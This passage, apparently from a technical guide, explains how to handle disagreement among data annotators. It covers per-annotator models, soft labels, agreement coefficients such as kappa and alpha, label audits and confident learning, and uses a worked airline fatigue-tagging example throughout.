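The researchers trained one network on the Gab posts with 18 outputs, each predicting a single annotator's label. The outputs share every layer except the last, so all of them benefit from every post. To get a single answer, they took the majority of the 18 predictions. This matched the annotators' majority label better than a network trained on majority labels, with an F1 score of 59.5 against 57.3. Training 18 separate networks gave only 53.5, presumably because some annotators had labelled too few posts.

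The gain came with more missed hate speech. The network with separate outputs found 60% of the posts that the majority called hateful, compared with 69% for the network trained on majority labels, but its flags were correct more often (59% compared with 50%). A platform that worries most about missing hate speech might prefer the network trained on majority labels. On a second data set, of emotions in Reddit posts, the separate outputs did better for two emotions out of six. After the researchers removed annotators with few labels, the separate outputs did better for four, though the ranges of scores largely overlapped.

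Separate outputs also show where annotators are likely to disagree, so a platform can send those posts to a human moderator. On the Gab posts, the predicted labels varied more when the network's answer was wrong (average variance of 0.170) than when it was right (0.049).

This may not carry over to other tasks. In *Will Annotators Disagree?*, Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which arguments people would disagree about when identifying the human values behind them. Models of the individual annotators did worse than random guessing, with F1 scores of 0.25 to 0.36 against 0.51. Models trained to predict disagreement directly scored 0.65 to 0.80. The comparison somewhat favours the direct models, because the researchers could balance those models' training data by adding paraphrased examples.

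*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2025 contest that compared many such systems on the same data. On an irony data set with 506 annotators, only the winning team clearly beat a program that always gave the most common label, with an error rate of 28.9% compared with the program's 31.6%. Results were far better on two data sets where the same four people had labelled everything. There the best systems also used the annotators' written explanations, which must have made their labels easier to predict. The overall winners found that examples of a person's earlier labels helped a lot, while age, gender and other demographic details hardly mattered.

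Every annotator in the contest's test data had also appeared in the training data. But a platform would want to know how its users will react, and most of them have never labelled anything. Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, note that models of individual annotators perform poorly on new people. They group annotations by the values behind them, for example by clustering the reasons people give, and predict a label for each group. This gave better predictions than earlier methods on several data sets, but someone still has to decide which group's label to use.

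### Training on the distribution of labels

A simpler way to keep disagreement is to train on the share of annotators who chose each label. If three of five people call a post offensive, the target is 0.6 instead of 1. Developers call these targets soft labels. Listing each person's label as a separate example has much the same effect, since training moves a score towards the share of labels. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) shows that drawing one annotator's label at random on each pass gives the same objective, on average, as training on the share.

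Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, compared soft labels with majority labels on three data sets. With soft labels, the distance between the model's predicted label shares and the annotators' actual shares fell by 32% on average. Accuracy, meaning agreement with the most common label, rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on a data set about whether one sentence follows from another, but did not change noticeably on the politeness or photograph data. The models' uncertainty also matched the annotators' disagreement more closely, though on the sentence data the correlation between the two rose only from 0.13 to 0.28, which is still weak.

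Soft labels seem to help most with ambiguous cases. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026), they raised accuracy on a set of ambiguous images by 4.0 to 7.1 points, on top of any gain from correcting the labels. But *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) objects that measuring how closely a model matches its annotators tests whether it reproduces human disagreement, not whether it leads to good decisions.

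Neither approach corrects the airline's labels. Suppose two analysts label fatigue according to whether the report mentions tiredness, and a third labels every case correctly. The soft label is then 0.33 for fatigue cases that don't mention tiredness and 0.67 for rested crews who do. Applying a 50% threshold gives the same labels as the first two analysts' rule. A network with a separate output for each analyst would learn the third analyst's judgements as far as the text allows, but the airline would need a reason to trust that output over the other two.

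Still, the scores of 0.33 and 0.67 mark exactly the 120 reports that the majority got wrong, so the airline would know which ones to investigate. A merged column would have hidden them. If all three analysts followed the rule, the scores would not show any disagreement.

### The dispute over preserving disagreement

Researchers who want to preserve disagreement argue that it is informative on subjective matters. Singh and colleagues say that when annotators legitimately disagree, the distribution of their labels is the correct target, not a noisy estimate of it. Plank wants developers to test models against that distribution too, and observes that most papers on learning from disagreement still test against a single label. Munir and colleagues object that statistical methods for merging labels treat a minority's view as error.

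Suppose a comment targets a group that makes up a tenth of the population, and offends 90% of that group but only 10% of everyone else. Then 18% of people find it offensive. If five randomly chosen annotators voted on it, a majority would flag it only about 4% of the time. The choice of annotators can also matter in practice. Munir and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing the make-up of a simulated jury altered 14% of decisions about toxic comments.

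The argument for merging labels is that someone has to make a single decision. A moderator has to remove a post or leave it up, and an airline has to decide whether to change a roster. Some annotators are also wrong. They misread a post, ignore the definition or click at random, and keeping their labels preserves their mistakes. Of the 1,228 people who signed up for the first part of the stereotype study, the researchers excluded 371, mostly or entirely for failing basic checks on whether they understood the definition of hate speech. *Don't Blame the Data, Blame the Model* (Anand, Mokhberian and colleagues, 2024) favours learning from individual labels but concedes that some minority votes may be noise. Its model learned to predict minority votes that a model trained on merged labels missed. But this shows only that the dissent is predictable, like the former freight pilot's fatigue tags,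 and not that it is correct.

*Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (2023) trains on soft labels but tests on cases with high agreement, where it treats the true label as fairly certain. This would be a poor test for the airline. The three analysts agree on 880 reports, and the mention rule labels all of them correctly, so a classifier that had learned the rule would get a perfect score.

A developer can keep the experts' labels separate until the end and then apply a decision rule, so the two sides disagree less about training than it may seem. Choosing the rule is harder and depends on the construct being measured.

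Once the codebook defines "contributed", whether fatigue contributed to an incident is a question of fact. If 60% of analysts say it did, the probability that it did isn't necessarily 60%, and a lone dissenter may be right. The airline should keep a record of the disagreement while it helps identify reports that need investigating, then replace the votes with what the investigation establishes. If the evidence is permanently lost, the airline can give a probability, but it should reflect how often fatigue was found to have contributed in similar cases rather than how many analysts voted for it. Without evidence of the correct answers, it can be hard even to evaluate combined labels, as the consensus labels of the intensive-care consultants showed.

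An investigator has no comparable fact to find about whether a post is offensive, so a platform has no better evidence than the distribution of people's reactions, which averaging discards. But that distribution depends on who is asked. Eighteen research assistants can't represent a platform's users, however carefully a model preserves their differences. The platform must decide whose reactions count and how many objections are enough to remove a post. For instance, it could remove a post if half of the people the post targets would find it offensive. Such a rule gives each post a single answer, and users can see the rule and dispute it.

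Much of what moderators label lies between the two. For example, a Gab user wrote that traitors deserve to be shot, and a third of the post's annotators called it hate speech. The annotators may have disagreed about how menacing the post was, which is partly a matter of reaction, or about whether the definition protects "traitors" as a group. The platform can settle the second question by adding a sentence to the codebook.

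## What agreement measures show and what they miss

Before training on expert labels, most teams have two or more annotators label some of the same cases and report an agreement coefficient, which measures how far the annotators agree beyond chance. A high value does not prove that the labels are correct, because annotators can also agree by making the same mistakes. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, point out that two observers of an event may share a prejudice and both be wrong. Many teams still treat a high value as proof. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), for example, reports a value of 0.737 for its two annotators and describes this as establishing "a reliable ground truth".

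### Observed agreement, chance agreement and kappa

Observed agreement is the share of cases that two annotators label the same way. It is hard to interpret alone, because even annotators who label at random will sometimes agree. If two analysts each tag a random 20% of reports, on average they will both tag 4% and both leave 64% untagged, so they will agree on 68%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

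kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two annotators would agree if each tagged reports at random, at their usual rate. The numerator is the amount by which their actual agreement exceeds chance agreement, and the denominator is the largest amount by which it could.

Suppose two analysts apply the mention rule to the 1,000 invented reports, and each independently misapplies it to a random 2% of them. Each analyst tags about 174 reports. By chance, both would tag 3.0% of the reports and both would leave 68.3% untagged, so chance agreement is 71.3%. They actually agree on 96.1%. Kappa is therefore (0.961 − 0.713) / (1 − 0.713), or about 0.86, which most researchers would consider excellent, even though the rule misses 80 of the 200 fatigue cases.

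The table compares these analysts with two of the hurried analysts, who judge fatigue itself but enter the wrong tag on a random 15% of reports. The last column covers a different tag, which truly applies to only 10 of the 1,000 reports. The analysts in that column know when the tag applies but make random slips on 2% of reports.

| | Mention rule, 2% slips | Fatigue itself, 15% slips | Rare tag, 2% slips |
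|---|---|---|---|
| Both analysts tag | 154 | 163 | 10 |
| Only one tags | 39 | 255 | 39 |
| Neither tags | 807 | 582 | 951 |
| Observed agreement | 96.1% | 74.5% | 96.1% |
| Chance agreement | 71.3% | 58.8% | 94.3% |
| Kappa | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.32 |

An individual rule-follower is right about fatigue in 86% of reports and a hurried analyst in 85%, so their labels are almost equally accurate. The hurried analysts' labels are much better for training, because a classifier can average out their random slips but will learn the rule-followers' mention rule. A reviewer who saw only the kappas would still keep the rule-followers' labels and reject the hurried analysts'.

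The analysts in the last column make mistakes in only 2% of their judgments. With that error rate, their kappa for fatigue would be 0.88, but for the tag in this column it is 0.32 because the tag is rare. Each analyst applies it to about 30 reports, and about 20 of those tags are mistakes.

Researchers disagree about whether a coefficient should fall this far when one label is much more common than the other. Di Eugenio and Glass (2004), in *The Kappa Statistic*, describe two pairs of annotators who each agree on 90 of 100 items. Kappa is 0.80 for the pair who use both labels equally often and slightly below zero for the pair who use one label 95% of the time. Di Eugenio and Glass want to count both pairs as in substantial agreement. Artstein and Poesio reply that reliability means being able to tell the categories apart, so annotators have to agree on the rare one. Their argument fits the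 example well, since the annotators in the second pair each used the rare label five times but never on the same item.

### When another coefficient is needed

Cohen's kappa works for two annotators who label the same cases with unordered categories. With three or more annotators, researchers often use Fleiss' kappa, which counts the agreeing pairs of labels on each case. It requires the same number of labels for every case, but different people can label different cases. It also calculates chance agreement from everyone's pooled labels, whereas Cohen's kappa uses how often each annotator chose each category.

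Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing labels, so it suits an office where some reports have two labels and others four. Its formula uses disagreement:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Krippendorff's alpha lets the researcher choose how much each kind of disagreement counts. If all disagreements count equally, alpha is almost identical to Fleiss' kappa. On an ordered scale, the researcher can count small disagreements less than large ones. For example, if two intensive-care consultants rate patients from A (stable) to E (severe), A against B is a smaller disagreement than A against E. Weighted kappa also allows this for two annotators. In its common quadratic version, the penalty grows with the square of the distance, so A against E counts 16 times as much as A against B.

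The choice of agreement coefficient can change the result substantially. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people scored 168 computer-generated images. Quadratic-weighted kappa averaged 0.531 across pairs of annotators, while Fleiss' kappa for the same labels was 0.350. Artstein and Poesio say that weighted coefficients are often more suitable but harder to interpret, because there may be several reasonable ways to set the weights.

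### The 0.67 and 0.8 thresholds

Many researchers in computational linguistics regard a coefficient above 0.8 as good and one from 0.67 to 0.8 as tolerable. These thresholds come from Klaus Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis, in which researchers code texts to draw conclusions from them. He had noticed that correlations between hand-coded variables tended not to be significant when reliability was below 0.8. According to Artstein and Poesio, he was very tentative about 0.67 and later treated 0.8 as the minimum for serious work. Medical researchers often use a more lenient scale, on which 0.61 to 0.80 counts as "substantial".

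A small choice in how kappa is calculated can decide whether labels pass. Di Eugenio and Glass give an example in which two annotators agree on 125 of 150 items, and all 25 disagreements go in the same direction. Kappa is 0.672 if it is calculated from each annotator's own tagging rates, as Cohen's version is, and 0.663 if the rates are pooled. Sample size matters more than this choice. If the two rule-followers had both labelled only 100 reports, the margin of error on their kappa of 0.86 would be about 0.13 either way. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, recommends always publishing a confidence interval.

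A more serious problem is that the thresholds ignore what kind of errors annotators make. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, tested this with simulated data, where they knew the true labels. They generated 3,000 cases, each with a true label from five categories and one feature with five possible values. They then added errors to the labels to imitate a human annotator and trained a neural network on 2,000 of the cases. They tested it on the other 1,000, first against the labels with errors, which are all a developer normally has, and then against the true labels.

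The simulations covered 200 amounts of error, with kappas from 0 to 1, and eight strengths of the relationship between the feature and the true label. The annotator made random mistakes in one set of simulations and overused the least common label in the other.

When the mistakes in the labels were random, the network was more accurate than it appeared, because it often gave the right answer where the test label was wrong. This happened even at very low kappas. Overuse of a label made the network look more accurate than it was, because the network learned to overuse the same label and its errors matched those in the test labels.

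The kappa below which measured accuracy was too high depended on how well the feature predicted the true label. When the feature was a very strong predictor, this happened only below a kappa of about 0.55. With moderate and strong predictors, it already happened at kappas that researchers commonly tolerate. With a weak predictor, it could happen even above 0.8, presumably because the network had little to learn besides the annotator's habit.

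So no single threshold can show that labels are fit for training. A developer with plenty of data can use labels with a kappa of 0.4 if the errors are random, but systematic errors can mislead her even when kappa is 0.8. The simulations cover only one feature and one kind of bias, so the exact turning points will not carry over to other data. The simulations may also be too optimistic, because in them heavier overuse of a label lowered kappa, whereas two analysts who follow the mention rule without slips have a kappa of 1.

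Artstein and Poesio accept that agreement predicts machine-learning success poorly, but argue that its purpose is to test whether a codebook is clear enough for different people to apply it the same way. They add that a pattern a machine can learn may still mean nothing. Low agreement is a good reason to look at the codebook, however well a classifier could learn the labels.

Reidsma and Carletta advise looking for patterns in the disagreements by taking only the cases on which two annotators disagree and testing whether one annotator's label predicts the other's. This can't work for a yes-or-no tag, because the two labels on a disputed report are always opposite. The airline could instead check whether disputes are concentrated in certain reports, such as those about night flights. This check would reveal the former freight pilot's habit. It would show no pattern if both annotators followed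 the rule, because their 39 disputed reports are random slips and they agree on nearly all of the 120 reports that the rule gets wrong.

### Agreement by category, by pair and over time

An overall coefficient can hide a category that annotators can barely recognise. One measure of agreement on a single tag is twice the number of reports that both analysts tagged, divided by the total number of times they applied the tag. For the rare tag above, this is 20 out of 59, or 34%. The same calculation for reports without the tag gives 98%. A developer who wants to find the rare cases learns far more from these two figures than from a kappa of 0.32.

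She would also learn less from Gwet's AC1, a coefficient designed to stay stable when one category is rare. It is 0.96 for the same labels, although two-thirds of each analyst's tags are wrong.

Counting how often annotators confuse each pair of categories shows which definitions need work. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three annotators labelled the sentiment of tweets. Their most common disagreement by far was between negative and neutral (1,448 cases), and it got worse in later batches. Haste does not obviously explain the confusion. The annotators sped up from about 20 seconds per tweet in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch, but they spent about as long on tweets they disagreed about as on those they agreed about. A clearer rule for mildly negative tweets might help more than asking annotators to slow down.

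Comparing pairs of annotators can show who differs from the rest. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) reports that agreement on whether a text was stigmatising fell to 39% in the third round of labelling, when a new annotator joined. The newcomer's AC1 was only 0.08 with one returning annotator and 0.11 with the other. The team discussed the disagreements and revised its guidelines.

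A newcomer who disagrees with colleagues may be right. Among the three analysts whose votes the airline combined, kappa is 1 between the two who follow the mention rule, but only 0.59 between either of them and the third analyst, who is accurate. A manager who retrained the analyst who agreed least with the others would retrain the only accurate one.

Having the same person label items twice helps separate inconsistency from stable differences between people. *Consistency is Key* (2023) searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported this check. In its own experiment, 16 crowdworkers labelled 50 items in each of four tasks, including detecting offensive language, then labelled them again two weeks later. On average, they repeated their earlier answer 74.2% of the time and agreed with each other 66.7% of the time. Much of the disagreement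 between people may therefore have come from individuals' own inconsistency, as it did when Ergai's safety professionals repeated their HFACS survey. The study deliberately used items that earlier annotators had disagreed about, so both figures are probably lower than they would be for ordinary data.

Experts are also inconsistent over time. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), where people identified techniques of social influence, experts' alpha with their own earlier labels averaged 0.514. Alpha between experts was 0.383 in the first round and 0.405 in the second. Some of the change in a person's labels may come from learning, so perfect self-agreement isn't always desirable.

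*Consistency is Key* also tested whether repeat labelling can reveal why people disagree. If annotators disagree with each other but each give the same answers when asked again, they may hold different views, and if their own answers change too, the item may be ambiguous. To check this, two experts classified the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. The idea is plausible, but the experiment did not support it, because the experts had great trouble agreeing on the classification and their final answers did not explain the agreement rates.

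Changes in one person's labels can follow a pattern too. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, studied an expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment's role in the story, then repeated the work months later. The expert put the boundaries in much the same places. The sequence of roles was similar, but each role began one step earlier or later than before. The study covered one reader and three texts, so it shows only that such shifts can occur. If they are common, averaging a person's repeated labels would remove slips but not these shifts.

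High self-agreement does not prove that an annotator is accurate. The sole annotator in *Correction as Annotation* (2026), an expert in Latin, made the same grammatical decisions at least 99.3% of the time when a phrase recurred weeks or months later. The paper notes that this consistency does not show that a second annotator would have made the same decisions.

### Whether human agreement limits a model

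*Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance* (Boguslav and Cohen, 2017) identifies six papers describing 20 systems that had scored higher than the agreement between human annotators. Among these systems, median performance was 0.84 and median agreement was 0.75. Many researchers believe that a model cannot agree with annotators more than the annotators agree with each other. Boguslav and Cohen traced this claim to papers by prominent researchers, but neither they nor a professional literature search service could find a source that established it.

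They searched specifically for counterexamples, so the 20 systems do not show how often models exceed human agreement. They also compared the systems' F1 scores with agreement scores, some of them corrected for chance, and the two measures are not always on the same scale.

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, avoided both problems by simulating annotators and using the same measure for them and the models. Two noisy annotators each labelled half of 1,000 training cases, and both labelled 100 test cases. Over 100 repetitions, kappa averaged 0.16 between the annotators but about 0.35 between the model and an annotator. Models also tended to perform better in simulations where the annotators agreed more, which may be why people treat agreement as a limit on model performance.

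A model can agree with each of the hurried analysts more often than they agree with each other. The two analysts agree on 74.5% of reports (a kappa of 0.38), while a classifier that judged every report correctly would agree with either analyst on 85% (a kappa of 0.60). This is because a slip by either analyst can make the two disagree, but a faultless classifier disagrees with an analyst only when that analyst slips.

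Models can fall short of human agreement when they lack information that people use. In a second set of simulations, Richie and colleagues gave the annotators information that they withheld from the model. In many conditions, the model still agreed with the annotators more than the annotators agreed with each other, but when the missing information was important enough, the annotators agreed more with each other.

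Some researchers still treat human agreement as a limit on model performance. *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* (2026), for example, describes human annotations as establishing "a clear upper bound on achievable performance". This belief can do harm, because developers may stop improving a model once it reaches human agreement, or pay for new labels when the old ones would be good enough.

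A model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other without being better than they are. The two analysts both apply the mention rule with occasional slips, and they agree with each other on 96.1% of reports. A classifier that learned the rule perfectly would agree with each of them on 98%, but it would still miss 80 fatigue cases.

Comparisons with merged labels need even more care. Majority labels contain fewer slips than one annotator's labels, so they are easier to match. The model that scored images in *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* had a kappa of 0.729 with the majority label of four annotators, higher than the kappa between any two of them. But its kappas with the individual annotators were between 0.532 and 0.581, within the range between pairs of annotators. *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026) gives a similar warning about ratings of scientific figures. Its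 best system came within one point of the average human rating 93.4% of the time, while pairs of people came within one point of each other 71.5% of the time. A fair comparison would test one person's ratings against the average of the others' ratings.

### Dividing disagreement among items, annotators and occasions

Chew and colleagues propose a statistical model that estimates how much each source contributes to labelling errors. In simplified form:

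log-odds of an error = baseline + item + annotator + occasion

The odds are the chance of an error divided by the chance of no error, and the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. The item term is high for cases that confuse everyone. The annotator term is high for people who often make errors, and the occasion term covers temporary conditions such as tiredness or distraction.

The model needs a definition of error, and Chew and colleagues use two. In the first, each item has one true label for all annotators, and an error is any other label. In the second, the true label can differ between annotators, and an error is a label that the annotator who gave it later rejects.

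They applied both versions to data that Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had collected in *VariErr NLI* to separate mistakes from defensible differences. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences by whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. They could choose more than one label and had to explain each choice in a sentence. At least a month later, the annotators judged whether each of the 1,933 explanations, including their own, made sense for its label. They were not told who had written each one.

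In one item, annotators read that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents and had to decide whether they can cost as much as $5. One annotator answered yes, one saw a contradiction, and two thought the text did not give the answer. On review, the annotator who had answered yes and the one who had seen a contradiction both rejected their own answers, although two colleagues still accepted the contradiction.

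Alpha was 0.35 for the original labels. It rose to 0.50 when Weber-Genzel and colleagues kept only labels that the original annotator still accepted, and to 0.69 when they kept only those that at least two of the other three annotators accepted. The first increase suggests that some of the disagreement came from mistakes. The second is less informative, because removing labels that other annotators reject naturally increases agreement.

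For the shared-truth version, Chew and colleagues treated the label with the most favourable judgements on each item as the truth. The odds of an error were about nine times as high on ambiguous items as on others (95% confidence interval 7.3 to 11.2). In the model's baseline case, the chance of an error rises from about 6% to about 35%. Sentence length and shared vocabulary made no clear difference.

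The ninefold figure follows largely from the definitions of ambiguity and error. Chew and colleagues counted an item as ambiguous if the annotators had judged more than one label valid. Only one label per item could be the consensus, so they counted any other valid label as an error. They acknowledge that they derived ambiguity from the annotations and describe it as a diagnostic, not a cause. To show that ambiguous wording causes errors, people outside the study would first need to rate the sentences for ambiguity.

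Despite its name, the occasion term also cannot show how much a person's labels change from day to day, because the annotators labeled the sentences only once. Chew and colleagues treated two definitions of error as two occasions. The first depended only on whether a label matched the consensus. The second also depended on whether the annotator still accepted the explanation, and a label that differed from the consensus counted as correct if the annotator had rejected the explanation.

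Under the individual-truth version, how often annotators rejected their own labels depended very little on the item but varied widely among the four annotators. The odds of rejection were about a third lower on ambiguous items. Chew and colleagues infer that people find their own readings coherent even when others disagree. Here too, the definition of ambiguity contributes to the result, because an annotator who stands by an unusual label can make the item count as ambiguous.

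### Testing for one truth or several

Chew and colleagues also propose a test of whether a task has one shared truth or several. It models the chance that one annotator, acting as judge, accepts another's label, and divides the variation among four sources. If most of it comes from the items, the annotators probably share one idea of the truth and find some items hard. If it comes mainly from the people who wrote the labels and from particular pairs of writer and judge, the annotators may have different but stable ways of reading. In the results, a larger variance means that the source matters more:

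| Source of variation | Variance | What it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | 1.16 | Some judges accept more labels than others |
| Item | 0.94 | Labels on some items are harder to accept |
| Pair of writer and judge | 0.23 | Some people accept each other's labels more readily |
| Writer | 0.02 | Some people's labels are more acceptable to everyone |

Chew and colleagues' figures seem to give only mixed support to their conclusion that the data fit several truths better than one. Their formula for several truths requires the writer and pair variances to be much larger than the item variance, but the item variance is about four times the pair variance and nearly 50 times the writer variance. Their conclusion relies heavily on the differences between judges, which they also count as evidence of individual truths, but a judge who accepts almost everything may simply be lenient.

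The study had only four annotators, three master's students in computational linguistics and one of the researchers who created the data. That is too few to estimate reliably how much annotators in general differ. The sentences came from a collection already known for disagreement, so the balance might be different in ordinary data. Chew and colleagues also caution that two annotators may accept each other's labels because they share a shortcut or had the same training. They describe the test as evidence for several truths rather than proof.

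Shared shortcuts are a greater problem for the shared-truth version because it treats the consensus as the truth. Its item term could in principle include an error that every annotator makes, but in practice, if everyone gives the same wrong label and accepts it on review, the model treats that label as true and records no error. For analysts who all followed the mention rule, it would count their occasional slips as errors and the rule's 120 wrong labels as correct. Like the methods for combining labels, it cannot detect shared bias without outside evidence.

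## Auditing the labels

A label audit can reveal errors that a whole office shares, which agreement coefficients miss. Auditors re-examine a sample of labeled cases, preferably with evidence the annotators lacked, and estimate how many labels are wrong and what pattern the errors follow.

Suppose the airline audits the 1,000 reports, which its analysts labeled by applying the mention rule without mistakes. They tagged 160 reports, including 40 in which fatigue played no part, and left 840 untagged, including 80 in which fatigue did play a part. When the audit starts, the safety office knows only the totals, 160 and 840.

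### Sampling tagged and untagged reports

If the office re-reads only the 160 tagged reports, because there are few of them and they make up its fatigue statistics, it will find the 40 false tags but none of the 80 missed cases, which are all among the untagged reports. Removing the false tags would also make the fatigue count less accurate, lowering it from 160 to 120 when the true number is 200.

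Now suppose the auditors also draw 200 of the 840 untagged reports at random and find that fatigue contributed in 19 of them, or 9.5%. The margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.095 × 0.905 / 200) ≈ 0.041

The 95% interval therefore runs from about 5.4% to 13.6%. Multiplied by 840, this gives a range of roughly 46 to 114 missed cases, with an estimate of 80. Even at the low end, the analysts missed more than a quarter of all fatigue cases. The range is slightly too wide because the formula ignores that the auditors read almost a quarter of the untagged reports. Correcting for this narrows it to about 50 to 110.

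The auditors have now read 360 reports and found 59 wrong labels, or 16%. This overstates the error rate, because they read every tagged report but only 200 of the 840 others. Each missed case they found therefore represents 840/200, or 4.2, missed cases. The 40 wrong tags plus 19 × 4.2 missed cases make about 120 wrong labels, which is 12% of the data.

Random samples work badly for rare categories. If the analysts missed two cases of hypoxia, a random fifth of the reports has a 64% chance of containing neither. Auditors can read more of the reports that mention headaches or cabin pressure, as long as they also sample the rest and weight each group by its size.

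A sample can also give too low an estimate for reasons other than chance. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) describes an audit of 400,000 scanned documents that researchers use to compare document classifiers. The documents come from lawsuits against tobacco companies. Seven students spent about two years checking every label and found about 10.5% wrong, counting documents that fitted more than one of the 16 categories. Without those documents, the error rate in the training portion was 9.0%, whereas an earlier sample of 16,000 training documents had given 8.1%. Sampling error accounts for only about 0.4 points of the difference. Larson and Leach suggest that people who review a whole category see more borderline documents and notice patterns that a sample hides. They also revised their criteria during the full review, which may explain part of the gap.

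### Judging the reports again

The auditors shouldn't see the old labels, because someone who knows that a report has a fatigue tag will look for signs of fatigue and may well find some. The office should also shuffle the tagged and untagged reports together, so that the auditors can't tell from a report's place in the pile whether it was tagged.

Larson and Leach's students knew the old labels, because each student received batches of 1,000 documents from one category and marked whether each document belonged there. This method is quick, but it may have led them to accept doubtful labels. The project lead reviewed every label that a student rejected or was unsure about, but only a sample of the labels students accepted, so the true error rate could be higher than 10.5%.

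Auditors also need better evidence than the analysts had, such as duty rosters, sleep histories and interviews, so that they can apply Miller's two-part test for fatigue. They should come from outside the original team and judge whether fatigue contributed, rather than whether the analysts followed the codebook. If the codebook contained the mention rule, all 120 errors would look correct to an auditor who checked the labels against it.

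For some incidents, the evidence will have disappeared. Auditors should mark these "cannot tell", and the office should publish a range. If 20 of the 200 untagged reports were undecidable and 19 involved fatigue, the sample would contain between 19 and 39 fatigue cases. Scaled up to all the untagged reports, that would be 80 to 164 missed cases, even before allowing for sampling error.

### Patterns in the errors

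For each report, the auditors should record the reason for their decision and a few facts that might explain the analysts' label, such as the time of the flight, the office and whether the text mentions tiredness. The last of these settles the matter here:

| What the auditors found | Reports read | Tagged by the analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue contributed, tiredness mentioned | 120 | 120 |
| Fatigue contributed, tiredness not mentioned | 19 | 0 |
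| No fatigue, tiredness mentioned | 40 | 40 |
| No fatigue, tiredness not mentioned | 181 | 0 |

In all 360 reports, the tag corresponds to whether the report mentions tiredness. The error rates alone would not have shown this, so a developer might have assumed the errors were random and merely lowered the classifier's threshold.

In the tobacco documents, label error rates ranged from 1.5% for résumés to 31% for letters. Of the documents that Larson and Leach moved out of the letter category, 84% were memos. Of those they moved out of the invoice category, 87% were budgets. A clear rule for telling letters from memos would prevent more errors than a general instruction to take care.

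Auditing a sample corrects only the labels in that sample. Correcting the 19 missed cases leaves about 61 more among the 640 reports that nobody re-read. Once the office knows the pattern, it has to change the codebook and relabel those reports too.

### Duplicate reports

Labels are easier to check when a data set contains several reports of the same event. *On the unreliability of bug severity data* (Tian, Ali and colleagues, 2015) uses duplicate bug reports from three open-source projects. People who report a bug choose a severity label, from "trivial" to "blocker", and experienced developers later mark reports that describe the same bug. In Eclipse, about 51% of the duplicate reports belonged to a group with conflicting severity labels, compared with 37% in Mozilla and 29% in OpenOffice.

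The researchers left out reports labelled "normal", because it is the default and some people leave it unchanged. This removed more than three-quarters of the duplicates in each project. They read 437 of the groups with conflicting labels and judged that 95% described a single problem, so mistaken matches explain little of the disagreement. Sometimes the same person had reported the same bug twice with different labels.

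The 51% counts every report in a group of duplicates if any of their labels differ, so it does not mean that half the labels are wrong. If four people call a bug "major" and a fifth calls it "critical", all five reports count as inconsistent, even though the two labels are next to each other on the scale. If severity has one correct answer, at least one of two conflicting labels must be wrong, but the duplicates don't show which. Two matching labels could also both be wrong.

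At the airline, a captain and a first officer might file separate reports about the same flight. If only the captain mentions being tired, the analysts will tag that report but not the other. Several such pairs would strongly suggest that the analysts are responding to the wording. But if neither pilot mentions tiredness, the labels will match whether or not fatigue contributed.

### Confident learning

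When a data set is too large to re-read, developers often use software to find suspicious labels. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, describe a widely used method:

1. Split the data into, say, four parts. Train a classifier on three parts and use it to score the fourth, then rotate until every case has scores from a classifier that never saw its label.
2. For each label, average the scores that the classifier gives it on the cases that carry it. This average is the label's threshold.
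3. For each case, find the labels whose scores reach their thresholds. If the highest-scoring of these is not the label on file, flag the case.
4. Count the flagged cases for each pair of labels, such as "tagged fatigue, probably not fatigue". Scale the counts to the number of cases with each label to estimate how many labels are wrong.
5. Rank the suspicious cases, then remove them from training or send them to people to check.

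This method works well on the labels of a hurried analyst who enters the wrong tag on a random 15% of reports. If the text makes every case clear, an ideal classifier gives each report a score of 0.85 for its correct label. The thresholds are lower, at 0.56 for "fatigue" and 0.82 for "no fatigue", because wrong labels pull down the averages. Every mislabeled report therefore scores above the threshold for its correct label, and the method flags all 150 errors and nothing else.

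Northcutt and colleagues assume that the chance of an error depends only on the true category, not on the content of the case. Their example is that people are more likely to mislabel a leopard as a jaguar than as a bathtub. The mention rule breaks this assumption because it makes errors depend on the content of the case too. Chew and colleagues note that automated correction often relies on assumptions like this because researchers understand little about how annotation errors arise.

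If the analysts follow the rule perfectly, a classifier can predict every tag, so confident learning flags nothing. If an analyst misapplies the rule to a random 2% of reports, confident learning flags about 20 slips and estimates an error rate of 2%, although about 13.5% of the labels are wrong. Two or three of the flagged labels will happen to be right about fatigue, so "correcting" them would add errors.

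Confident learning can flag correct labels and miss wrong ones when one analyst is more accurate than her colleagues. Suppose one analyst telephones the crews and labels a random 100 of the 1,000 reports correctly, while her colleagues label the other 900 by whether the report mentions tiredness. About 12 of her labels differ from what her colleagues' rule would give. If the classifier also relies only on whether a report mentions tiredness, confident learning flags those 12 correct labels and none of her colleagues' 108 wrong ones.

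### Early results on well-known test sets

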